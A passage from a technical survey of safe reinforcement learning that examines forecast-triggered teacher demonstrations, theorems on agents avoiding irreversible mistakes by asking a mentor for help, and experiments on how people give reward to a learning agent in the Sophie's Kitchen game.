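This order improves on the 2010 protocol, in which the agent received a demonstration after a failed attempt. Here, the agent receives a demonstration before it acts if the forecast is low.

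### Why every demonstration is likely to help

The proof relies on the Simulation Lemma, as Abbeel and Ng's did. If the model's estimate of a policy's return is far off, following that policy will probably lead to a part of the environment where the model is inaccurate. Walsh and colleagues use this to sort episodes into the same three cases as in 2010.

In an *explore* episode, the agent's forecast is wrong by more than ε/k. The agent's own run will then probably expose an error in the model, so the agent can improve without a teacher. The overconfident agent in the table is an example. The forecast can also be too low. An agent that forecasts 9.2 when its true value is 10.5 gets no demonstration, but it is already doing better than the teacher.

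An *explain* episode is one in which the forecast is accurate but the agent's policy is worse than the teacher's by more than ε. Left alone, the agent could go on like this indefinitely, because its own runs keep confirming what its model already predicts. The teacher's rule always applies in this case, since

U_A ≤ V_A + ε/k < V_T − ε + ε/k = V_T − ((k − 1)/k)ε.

In an *exploit* episode, the forecast is accurate and the agent performs within ε of the teacher. Usually nothing more is needed, but an agent like the one that forecast 8.5 gets an extra demonstration.

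The argument about the pessimistic agent applies to every demonstration, whichever case the episode belongs to. Let U_T be the value of the teacher's policy in the agent's model. The agent chose the policy with the highest value in its model, so U_T is at most U_A. When U_A is below the threshold, the model therefore undervalues the teacher's policy by more than ((k − 1)/k)ε, which is at least ε/k because *k* is at least 2. The demonstration will then probably expose an error, and the learner can make only a limited number of errors.

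It follows that only *pessimistic* mistakes, which make some policy look worse than it is by more than ε/k, can bring the teacher in. The main theorem gives a bound on teacher interactions that is polynomial in the number of pessimistic mistakes, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). A "don't know" is never a pessimistic mistake, because the agent replaces it with the best possible outcome. This keeps the teacher's workload small, but it also means that ignorance of a dangerous place never brings the teacher in, however great the danger.

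### Why the agent has to report a forecast

A simpler rule would be to demonstrate whenever the agent does badly. Walsh and colleagues give an example in which this rule wastes the teacher's time, involving actions that work if at least one of several conditions holds (a disjunction). Suppose a door opens if any relevant switch is on, and the robot doesn't know which of *n* switches are relevant.

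An algorithm by Sayedi and colleagues learns this with at most n/3 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it answers "don't know" at most 3n/2 − 3M times. With 30 switches, it makes at most 10 mistakes, and if it makes all 10, it answers "don't know" at most 15 times. The algorithm predicts that the door will open whenever three or more untested switches are on. If the door stays shut, it can rule out all of those switches at once. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2014) later developed more algorithms for this trade-off in *Learning Disjunctions*.

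When this learner correctly predicts that the door will open, it learns nothing. A teacher who judged by results would see the robot fail and demonstrate how to open the door. But the robot already expected the demonstrated combination to work, so its model would not change, its next attempt might fail too, and the teacher would demonstrate again. A forecast avoids this problem because a robot that expects to succeed reports a high U_A, and the teacher then lets it discover its errors by failing.

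Walsh and colleagues mention other things the agent could report, such as its probability of reaching the goal or its entire model. They chose the expected return because it is a single number and is defined for any task of this kind. The example works because failure does little harm, since the robot loses only one move when a door stays shut. The same learner would be a poor choice for finding out which floor tiles bear weight, because a failed test could damage the robot.

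### A teacher who can only watch

If the agent cannot report a forecast, or the teacher does not trust the forecast, the teacher can let the agent run *m* times from the same start state, average the returns, and demonstrate if the average is below V_T − ((k − 1)/k)ε.

The teacher must not judge the agent too early, because an agent that is still exploring will look worse than it is. Walsh and colleagues define a *zone of tractable exploration*, the part of the environment in which the agent can learn to act well on its own in a polynomial number of steps. They took the idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*. The number *m* is enough runs for the agent to finish exploring this zone, plus enough for the teacher to estimate V_A to within ε/k.

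In this variant *k* must be at least 4, because there are now two errors to allow for, one in the teacher's estimate and one in the agent's model. With V_T = 10, ε = 2 and k = 4, each error is at most 0.5 and the threshold is 8.5. If the average return is below 8.5, the true return is below 9 and the agent's forecast is below 9.5. The model's value for the teacher's policy is therefore too low by more than 0.5, as the proof requires. With k = 2, an agent with an average just below 9 could have a forecast of nearly 11, and it might learn nothing from a demonstration.

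If returns lie between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 runs to estimate the average to within 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence, plus the exploratory runs. This version is therefore much worse than the main algorithm where bad runs do damage, because the teacher has to watch hundreds of them before showing the agent anything. García and Fernández do not distinguish the two versions when they describe a teacher who analyses the agent's return for each episode. In the main algorithm, the teacher acts on a forecast, before the agent has earned any return.

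### Blocks and a wumpus

Walsh and colleagues compared three agents in two simulated tasks. One used only KWIK learning and therefore always explored, one used only mistake-bound learning and therefore depended on demonstrations, and the third was the blended agent.

The first task was to stack toy blocks, with a penalty of 1 for every step. The pick-up and put-down actions each had a reliable version, which worked 80 per cent of the time and otherwise did nothing, and an unreliable version, which worked 20 per cent of the time. The agents knew what each action could do, but not how often it worked or which three or four conditions had to hold for it to work at all. As with the combination lock, an agent could learn little from a failure about which condition was missing. The teacher used the unreliable versions half the time.

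The exploring agent always forecast a high return, so it never received a demonstration and spent a very long time trying possible conditions. The demonstration-dependent agent learned the conditions from its first demonstration but kept receiving demonstrations for several more episodes, because its pessimism kept it from testing the probabilities. The blended agent usually needed only one demonstration. It then learned the probabilities by itself, faster than the demonstration-dependent agent, because it tried the actions it was unsure about instead of watching the teacher repeat familiar ones. In two of the 30 trials, bad luck made the blended agent's forecast too low, and it received an extra demonstration, at episode 5 in one trial and episode 19 in the other.

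An agent that learns the probabilities can choose the reliable version of an action, which takes 1.25 attempts on average to succeed. A teacher who picks between the two versions at random needs 2 attempts on average, and an agent that only copied the teacher would never do better than that.

The second task was a variant of Wumpus World, a standard test problem in which a player hunts a monster called the wumpus. This version had five locations in a row. The agent could move, shoot arrows or pick berries, and the wumpus moved at random. The agent lost 5 points if the wumpus was alive and earned 2 for picking a berry. The chance of killing the wumpus depended on the exact locations of both the agent and the wumpus, which left too many combinations for the agent to explore alone. The teacher knew the best places to shoot from and at, but it ignored the berries.

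For this task, the researchers gave the blended agent a KWIK learner for the rewards and a mistake-bound learner for the dynamics. Where the dynamics learner had little data, it predicted that nothing would change, which was usually pessimistic. The agent soon discovered that berries were worth picking, but it couldn't work out how to kill the wumpus, so its forecast fell sharply and the teacher began demonstrating in episode 2. Demonstrations became rarer until about episode 10. The demonstration-dependent agent quickly learned to hunt but rarely learned about the berries. The blended agent overtook it between episodes 5 and 10 and ended with an optimal policy that included both hunting and picking berries.

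These experiments support the claim about efficiency, at least for small problems with a competent teacher. They provide no evidence about safety during learning, because no action in either task could injure the agent or permanently prevent it from succeeding, and the reported results are forecasts, returns and the share of trials with a demonstration. If the wumpus could have eaten the agent, the first episodes would have been the most dangerous, and during those episodes the teacher was waiting for the forecast to fall.

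### The method at the top of the stairs

Walsh and colleagues do not present their method as a way of avoiding danger, but García and Fernández include it in their comparison of safe methods. They list its risk as an expected return below a threshold, so they treat a low expected return as the danger.

The staircase example shows how far apart the two can be. The teacher takes the corridor, which is worth 7.29, so with ε = 2 and k = 2 it demonstrates when the forecast is below 6.29. Suppose the robot knows the rewards but uses a KWIK learner for the dynamics, as Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison recommend for anything the robot can learn efficiently alone. At first the learner outputs "don't know" for every move, and the robot treats each such move as leading to a state worth 100, so its forecast is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The teacher therefore doesn't demonstrate, and the robot tries the unknown moves,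 including the one off the edge.

An early demonstration would teach the robot the corridor, but the step off the edge would still be a "don't know" and would still look better than the dock. To remove that attraction, the teacher would have to demonstrate the fall itself, perhaps in a simulator.

The robot might also have to fall more than once before it learns. If the floor beside the stairs makes it slip on one step in ten, it will fall about 18 times in the 185 steps needed for a rough estimate of that probability. The theorem formally requires much greater accuracy. With γ = 0.9 and a largest possible value of 100, every transition probability has to be right to within about 0.000007, which by the same inequality takes some 38 billion tries. Nobody would use these worst-case settings in practice, but they give an idea of how many steps the theory allows the agent to take.

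The danger remains even when the model is accurate, because the robot may still prefer the short route. If it falls on 15 per cent of its trips along that route, it correctly reports a return of 7.65, and the teacher has no reason to intervene.

The method of Walsh and colleagues lacks the automatic risk detector that García and Fernández recommend. García and Fernández add that an agent free to explore the whole environment should be ready to abandon its goal for safety, for example by asking a teacher for help. The method does have an automatic trigger, but it responds to low expectations, whereas the agent most likely to walk off the edge is the one with the highest expectations.

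### What can be said for it, and what would fix it

The method may still make learning safer, because it removes a very large number of wasted steps, any of which could be dangerous. Suppose each attempt at the 20-switch lock carried a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. An agent that needed all 1,048,576 attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident, and a single demonstration removes nearly all of that risk. Removing wasted steps helps when danger is spread thinly over many steps, but not when a single step is fatal and the agent is drawn to it. Martínez, Alenyà and Torras (2014) also warn, in *Finding Safe Policies in Model-Based Active Learning*, that a robot that learns from very few experiences may overlook crucial actions and settle on a simple policy that often runs into dead ends.

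A stronger reply is that the designer chooses which learner handles each part of the environment. In the wumpus task, the dynamics learner was pessimistic. If the robot by the stairs has the same kind of learner, it predicts that an untried move will leave it where it is. It then finds no way to reach the dock and predicts a return of 0. Since 0 is below 6.29, the teacher demonstrates the corridor before the robot has moved. After that, the algorithm that earlier sent the robot over the edge keeps it in the corridor, because the robot expects to gain nothing by trying the edge.

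Walsh and colleagues assign the learners by how hard something is to learn, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. A stairwell is easy to learn about, so their rule leaves it to the robot. The most direct fix would be to assign learners by danger instead. Whenever a "don't know" concerned a move that might be irreversible, the agent would plan as if the move had the worst possible result. If it had no other good route, its forecast would fall and the existing rule would bring in the teacher. Otherwise, it would stay on the good route.

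The method would still need two additions. The agent should report its estimated chance of entering a dangerous or unfamiliar state along with its expected return, so that a teacher could object to the 7.65-point route. It should also be able to ask for help in the middle of an episode, because a random event can put it somewhere that no demonstration covered. These changes would bring back much of the work that the 2011 method was designed to save. In the worst case, the number of situations the teacher has to cover would again be proportional to the number of combinations of square and move, which is 400 here. Theorists have since proved results about pessimistic agents that ask a mentor for help in roughly this way.

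### What later work took from it

Later researchers seem to have taken up the general idea more than the algorithm itself. Walsh's next paper on teaching, *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, written with Goschin, treats the teacher as a decision maker who can choose different policies to demonstrate different parts of the environment. That would work well for teaching about hazards, since someone who wants to warn a robot about the stairs needs to show something other than the best route to the dock.

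The most similar work comes from a robotics group in Barcelona. In *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations*, Martínez, Alenyà and Torras describe a robot that explores by itself and requests a demonstration when its task requires actions it does not know. They also consider the teacher's time more valuable than the robot's. They contrast their robot with the 2010 protocol, in which the teacher has to review the agent's actions, but do not discuss the 2011 forecast, which had already removed most of that work.

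Their next algorithm, *V-MIN* (Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, 2015), is even closer to the 2011 rule. The agent uses the optimism of R-max and has one additional action, asking the teacher, whose value is fixed at a number called Vmin. If no plan has a value of at least Vmin, asking is the best action. This is nearly the same test as comparing U_A with a threshold, except that the agent applies it and the user can raise the threshold during training. The paper cites the 2010 protocol but not the 2011 method, so the resemblance may well be a coincidence.

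*V-MIN* also includes a test with something like a dangerous state. A simulated car must reach its destination, and each move has a 35 per cent chance of causing a flat tyre. The short route has no spare tyres, so a flat there leaves the car stranded, while a longer route has spares. Over 250 runs, V-MIN always learned the longer route, with an average of 3.87 demonstrations. The group's previous algorithm needed only 2.65 but sometimes settled on the short route, because it had met no flat tyres in its first few episodes. In these experiments an agent treated an action as known after three experiences of it in similar circumstances, and three moves in a row avoid a flat 27 per cent of the time.

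The minimum that V-MIN required therefore made its final policy safer. But the agent began to look for a better route only after it had discovered the dead ends on the short one, and although a simulated car can start again after that, a real car might not be able to.

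## Proofs about avoiding irreversible mistakes by asking for help

Most of the guarantees described so far limit how often an agent fails and assume it can start again after each failure. A smaller group of results covers agents that get a single run with no resets but can ask a teacher (usually called a *mentor* in these papers) what to do in their current state.

### A low average risk is not enough

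Learning theorists often judge an agent by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with some better policy. The usual goal is for the average regret per step to approach zero as the run gets longer. An agent can meet this goal despite many early mistakes, because later good steps bring the average down.

Even a small risk of a fatal mistake at each step accumulates over time. The agent mentioned earlier, which is safe at each step with probability 0.999, has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps but only a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. Steadily reducing the risk may not be enough either. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. Over a million steps the average risk is only about 0.001 per cent per step, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the chance of surviving them all is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which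 is about one in a million. By the usual standard this agent learns successfully, although disaster is almost certain.

No agent can avoid irreversible mistakes in every environment without help. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two environments. In the first, one action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap, a state that earns nothing forever. The second environment swaps the two actions. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to choose blindly, so it runs a serious risk of entering the trap in at least one of them. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low-regret guarantees for wide classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

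### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result about *asymptotically optimal* agents. In any environment that a computer could simulate, the expected return of such an agent approaches the best still achievable from its current position. Even the broken robot at the bottom of the stairs meets this standard. They showed that such an agent has to explore so much that, with probability 1, it ends up either destroyed or *incapacitated*, meaning that it can no longer destroy itself even if it tries. For a capable agent in the real world, incapacitation would mean a large loss of ability.

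The proof considers an agent that stops trying something. Suppose a robot has jumped down the stairs 50 times with poor results and decides never to do it again. In one possible environment that matches all its experience so far, the 51st jump brings the maximum reward forever. The robot would be far from optimal there, so an agent that must be optimal in every possible environment has to jump again. The same argument applies after every later jump. If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is at most 0.7 per cent.

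The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. It also applies only to agents that initially treat every computable environment as possible. A robot that already knew enough about stairs to rule out the miraculous 51st jump could safely give up. A Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward may also stop exploring once the risk outweighs the likely gain. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, even though the agent is then not asymptotically optimal.

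The Mentee agent has a more modest goal, to do at least as well as a mentor. It explores only by letting the mentor choose the action, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simple test environment where some moves were irreversible, Mentee did better than its weak mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents.

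### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, made survival itself the objective. At each of T steps the agent sees an input xₜ, a description of its situation, and takes an action yₜ. The *payoff* μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability that this action avoids disaster, given that no disaster has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

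μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T),

which is its chance of getting through the whole run. The risks at different steps need not be independent, because each payoff is already conditional on survival up to that point.

The mentor has a fixed policy πᵐ, which may not be the best one. When the agent queries the mentor, it learns and takes πᵐ(xₜ), the mentor's action for the current input. The 2024 version of the paper defines regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's product on the same inputs. The version published a year later, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), uses *multiplicative regret*, the expected difference between the logarithms of the two products. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.98, both definitions give about 0.01. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001, the plain difference is still about 0.01, but the difference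 in natural logarithms is 4.6 because the agent is a hundred times less likely to survive.

Under either definition, the total regret, not just the average, has to approach zero as T grows. This means that a designer who plans a longer run can choose stricter settings to make the added risk of the entire run smaller. Regret doesn't shrink during a run, because later care cannot undo a risk the agent has already taken.

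The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. A robot that crosses a wet floor without falling, for example, doesn't know whether its chance of falling was 1 per cent or 30 per cent. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar restriction in systems that classify text, where the program either calls a costly expert or guesses and gets no feedback.

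### Reusing an answer in a similar state

An agent that never sees exactly the same input twice can stop asking only if an old answer tells it something about a new input. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this *local generalisation*. For some number L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The two payoffs on the left are the agent's chances of avoiding disaster in x if it takes the mentor's action for x and if it takes the mentor's action for x′. The right-hand side is L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, if the mentor said "turn left" at a spot 10 cm away and L is 0.1 per metre, turning left here raises the probability of disaster by at most 0.01 compared with doing what the mentor would do here.

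This assumption is less useful near a staircase. The mentor might say "forward" at one spot when the same move a centimetre further on would cause a fall. L would then have to be at least 100 per metre, and an answer given more than a centimetre away would guarantee nothing.

Plaut and his co-authors discuss a medical version of this problem in their follow-up paper. If the risk of cancer jumped when a spot on an X-ray grew from 3 mm to 3.1 mm, they argue, a good description of the two cases should place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the full description, but it needs to know how far the present input is from earlier ones. For the staircase, this distance measure would have to reflect a danger the robot has never met, so somebody has to build a good deal of safety knowledge into it.

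### Many small errors

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly doesn't survive although the mentor certainly would. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

Their construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into sections. Each section has its own right action, and knowing it gives no information about the right action in any other section. Both actions are safe at the border of a section, and the wrong one becomes more dangerous towards the middle.

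For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections, two actions and L = 1. Each wrong action then adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent with 1,000 queries can learn the right action in at most 1,000 sections. If it guesses in the other 9,000, it makes about 450,000 errors, and these small risks add up to leave it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving the run.

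### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that could be learned by standard methods if no mistake were fatal. A class is learnable in this sense if it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes a good learner makes even when an adversary picks the inputs. A class with a finite *VC dimension*, a looser measure of how varied the class is, is also learnable if the inputs don't cluster too heavily around special points.

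The rule "stop if the edge is closer than some threshold" is easy to learn when the distances are spread out, because few of them fall close to the unknown threshold. But an adversary can keep choosing distances ever closer to the threshold, so the learner may make an unlimited number of mistakes.

The algorithm stores a finite list of policies that approximates the class, a weight for each policy, and the mentor's earlier answers.

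1. With a small probability *p*, the agent queries the mentor and takes the mentor's action. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and notes which action that policy proposes.
3. It looks in the file for the nearest earlier input at which the mentor chose this same action. If that input is further away than a set distance, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to the file.
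4. If the input is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

The weights come from Hedge, a standard algorithm that normally receives feedback at every step on how well each policy did. Plaut and colleagues use a modified version that queries the mentor at random and updates the weights only after those queries. This part limits how many proposals are wrong, and the check in step 3 limits the harm from a wrong proposal. Even if the mentor would act differently here, the mentor chose the proposed action in a nearby situation, so by local generalisation taking it raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

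Suppose a single number describes each input and the run lasts a million steps. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Plaut and colleagues' settings give *p* = 0.1 and a maximum distance of 0.0001. The agent makes about 100 wrong moves and about 100,000 queries. Each wrong move adds at most 0.0001 × L to the risk, so together they add at most about 0.01 × L. With *n* numbers per input, the total regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so both the regret and the share of steps with a query approach zero as T grows.

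This argument depends mostly on local generalisation. Without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid mistakes entirely. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can do this in general without constantly querying the mentor, even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

### Earning reward as well as surviving

The 2024 version did not settle whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions determine which states it reaches later. Its definition of regret has a gap in this setting because it compares the agent and the mentor only on inputs the agent has encountered. Once the robot is rolling too fast to stop before the stairs, the mentor would fall too, so the fall itself adds no regret. A designer can close the gap by counting the moment the fall becomes unavoidable as the disaster.

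In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) closed this gap by comparing the robot's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start. If the robot lies at the bottom of the stairs while the mentor would keep reaching the charging dock, the robot's regret includes all the reward it misses from then on. They proved that both the average regret per step and the rate of queries can approach zero with infinitely many possible states and no resets. A journal version followed in 2026.

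The algorithm is almost the same as before, and the proof relies on the agent never seeing the payoffs. Its behaviour cannot depend on them, so a single run satisfies the safety bound for every payoff function that obeys local generalisation. "Disaster" can therefore stand for missing any particular set of states. If the agent adds little risk of missing any such set, it must visit good states nearly as often as the mentor would, and so earn nearly as much reward. This step requires local generalisation to hold for the environment's transition probabilities too.

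The number of queries depends heavily on *n*, the number of quantities that describe a state. Leaving out constants, the bound gives these figures:

| Quantities describing the state | Share of steps with a query in a million-step run | Length of run needed to bring the share down to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10 per cent | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | 53 per cent | 10⁴⁴ steps |

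A camera image contains many thousands of quantities, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The agent needs so many queries partly because it starts with no data and has to cover the whole space of states. They expect that recordings made beforehand could improve the bounds significantly. This would combine demonstrations with queries, the combination that worked best in Li and Zhang's cliff example.

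### Acting only when every hypothesis agrees

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true, and needs no measure of distance. Each hypothesis describes how the environment behaves and how the mentor acts. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it.

Before each action, the agent checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If any of them implies that the mentor would never take that action, the agent delegates the decision to the mentor. After every step, the agent updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

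Suppose a robot in the dark knows that a stairwell is either on its left or its right, and that the mentor always avoids it. The robot would like to go left, but the mentor would never do so if the stairwell were there, so the robot lets the mentor choose. The mentor goes right, which rules out a stairwell on the right. From then on, the robot can go right without asking.

The guarantee requires the mentor to be *ε-sane*. In every state, the mentor must avoid all actions that reduce what the agent can achieve in the long run, and must choose a best action with probability greater than ε. With ε = 0.01, the mentor needs to choose a best action only slightly more than 1% of the time. The agent still approaches optimal performance, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only performance matching the mentor's.

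If the agent plans about *h* steps ahead (formally, h = 1/(1 − γ)), its total loss of reward grows as h^(3/4) and the number of delegations as h^(1/4). For h = 10⁸, these are a million and a hundred before multiplying by constants, but the constants are large. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound is uninformative unless *h* exceeds about 32 million.

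This method therefore requires prior knowledge. Kosoy's proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the bound gets worse as the number of hypotheses grows. For a real building, nobody could write a short list of hypotheses that was sure to include the true one.

### Assuming the worst about what has never happened

The method of Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison treats an unknown move as the best possible, which can lead the agent towards danger. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses a pessimistic agent instead. This agent ranks a possibly infinite list of world-models by the probability it assigns to each. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

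Suppose the robot assigns 60 per cent probability to a model in which the floor by the stairs is dry, 30 per cent to one in which it is slightly damp, and 8 per cent to one in which a fall is almost certain. With β = 0.85, the robot considers only the first two models and may take the short route. With β = 0.95, it must also consider the third, so it takes the corridor.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, which means that every plan might be ruinous. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

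Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for instance a robot breaking a window. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where *w* is the initial probability the agent gives to the true world-model. The number *c* concerns an altered copy of that model, which is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. It is the copy's initial probability divided by *w*.

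Until E happens, any observation that counts against the copy counts equally against the true model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore probably always keeps the copy among the models it considers. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks a different plan or defers. The designer doesn't have to define E or even think of it, as long as E is simple enough for the agent's models to represent.

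The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If *w* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01, keeping the probability below 1 per cent requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a while at the start helps, because the agent can then use its beliefs after that period as its initial beliefs. If this raised *w* to 0.5, β = 0.99995 would be enough.

This agent needs much less specific knowledge than Kosoy's, but far more computation. Cohen and Hutter say that it is tractable only with very simple sets of models, and their performance results cover only the limit, not how long the agent takes to approach it. The safety result applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent may be just as unlikely to make a useful discovery. It also covers only the first occurrence of an event, so if the mentor breaks a window, the theorem no longer rules out the agent breaking another.

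A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, even though "heads" earns 1 and "tails" earns only 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is.

### What the agent and the mentor must be able to do

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works only if the agent can tell that a situation is unfamiliar, and the proofs assume that it never fails to do so. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test in the video game CoinRun. The agent was trained with the coin always at the far right of the level, then met coins in other places. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random.

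These proofs also assume the mentor is safe. An agent that matches its mentor perfectly is no more likely to survive a long run than the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

Kosoy's method is even more sensitive to the mentor's mistakes, because the agent treats any action the mentor might take as safe. If a tired mentor stepped towards the stairwell once in a thousand times, the agent's check would permit that step every time. The agent would then take the step whenever it looked best under the agent's current hypothesis.

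The mentor must also know what to do in whatever state the agent has reached. Kosoy requires a safe choice in every state, and Plaut and colleagues define the mentor's policy for every input. A human driver may be excellent on an ordinary road but not know how to recover from a skid they would never have caused. But the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger in the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may not see that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even though they would never carry it out themselves. This is a reason to have the mentor choose the action when asked, rather than rely on the mentor to watch and step in.

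All these models assume that the mentor answers before anything else happens. In practice, a robot moving at one metre per second travels two metres if a person takes two seconds to reply. Plaut suggests that the agent should do nothing or follow a cautious fallback policy until help arrives, but the proofs don't cover this delay. Stopping may be safe for a robot on a level floor, but it isn't for an aircraft in flight. A designer would have to know a fallback policy that stays safe for as long as the mentor might take to reply.

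The amount of help needed is also a problem. Even in the easiest case in the table above, a million-step run involves about 32,000 queries. At ten seconds each, the mentor would spend about 88 hours answering them and would have to stay equally careful throughout.

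## Experiments on how people teach a learning agent

The proofs about asking for help assume a mentor who answers with an action, chooses it well and means by it exactly what the agent's program takes it to mean. Someone teaching a machine for the first time may do none of this. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab studied such teachers in experiments published between 2006 and 2008. Several earlier systems had let a person supply an agent's reward, on the assumption that this reward means the same thing as the reward in a standard learning problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested that assumption.

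### A kitchen with disasters

The experiments used a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen, which *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) describes in detail. Sophie is a simulated robot that stands between a shelf, a table and an oven and has to learn to bake a cake. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. The objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Their positions and contents give the kitchen about 10,000 states, and one successful recipe takes 28 actions.

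Some actions, such as putting the eggs in the oven, lead to a disaster state, which gives Sophie a reward of −1 and ends the attempt. The game then resets the kitchen and returns the robot to the start, but the robot keeps everything it has learned. Every other step short of the goal gives a reward of −0.04, which encourages short recipes.

The robot Sophie learns by Q-learning, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75, and chooses actions at random, favoring those with high Q-values. The player watches and can send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down. The program adds this number to the game's own reward for the latest action. Sophie doesn't wait for the player, apart from a short delay while the screen shows each action.

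With these settings, the player's messages initially affect learning far more than the reward for finishing the cake. At the first of 28 actions, the reward of 1 for the finished cake is discounted to 0.75²⁷, or about 0.0004. One strong message of approval immediately raises the entry for the latest action by about 0.3.

The penalty for a disaster also mainly discourages the last action before it. Suppose Sophie turns to the oven holding the eggs and puts them in. The entry for putting them in falls from 0 to −0.3, but the entry for turning towards the oven hardly changes, because Q-learning values a state by the best action available there, and Sophie could still have turned away. After the disaster, the robot is no less likely to carry the eggs to the oven, and only the player can teach it that the turn was a bad idea.

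### Players used reward to point ahead

In the first study, 18 people from the MIT campus community trained Sophie. According to their instructions, they could only give the robot feedback and could not tell it what to do. They could click on an object to attach a message to it, but this was only meant to show the experimenters what the player had in mind, and the learning program ignored which object they chose. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 journal article on the experiments, reports that 17 of the 18 players got Sophie to bake a cake by itself.

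Many players gave Sophie directions as well as feedback. For 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of the messages attached to objects were about the object Sophie had used last. The clearest evidence is that 15 players sent a reward to the bowl or tray while it was empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it that deserved praise, so the reward could only mean "pick this up". Several players also said in interviews that they meant such messages as directions.

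Standard Q-learning wrongly applies these messages to the action just taken. Suppose Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf and the player sends a reward of 1 about the bowl. The program raises its stored value for putting the flour back, which the player didn't want. The same error would be worse beside a staircase. If a robot stops at the edge and its teacher says "good" while pointing to the corridor, the program records walking to the edge as good.

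The players also gave far more praise than criticism, with positive rewards making up 69.8 per cent of a player's total on average. Most players showed this bias in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still acting almost at random, so better behaviour can't fully explain it. Some said they thought positive feedback would work better. In a later version of the game, players could direct a reward at the robot instead of at what was happening in the kitchen. According to MacQuarrie, positive and negative rewards then became more even. This suggests that some of the earlier praise was encouragement. An agent that cannot tell encouragement from approval will overrate the actions it took while being encouraged.

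Players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz had expected it to fall as they got used to the game. Players said they had noticed their feedback helping. They also noticed that attaching a message to an object made no difference, and most stopped doing it. People evidently adapt to the learner, so the meaning of a signal can change within a session.

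### A separate channel for guidance

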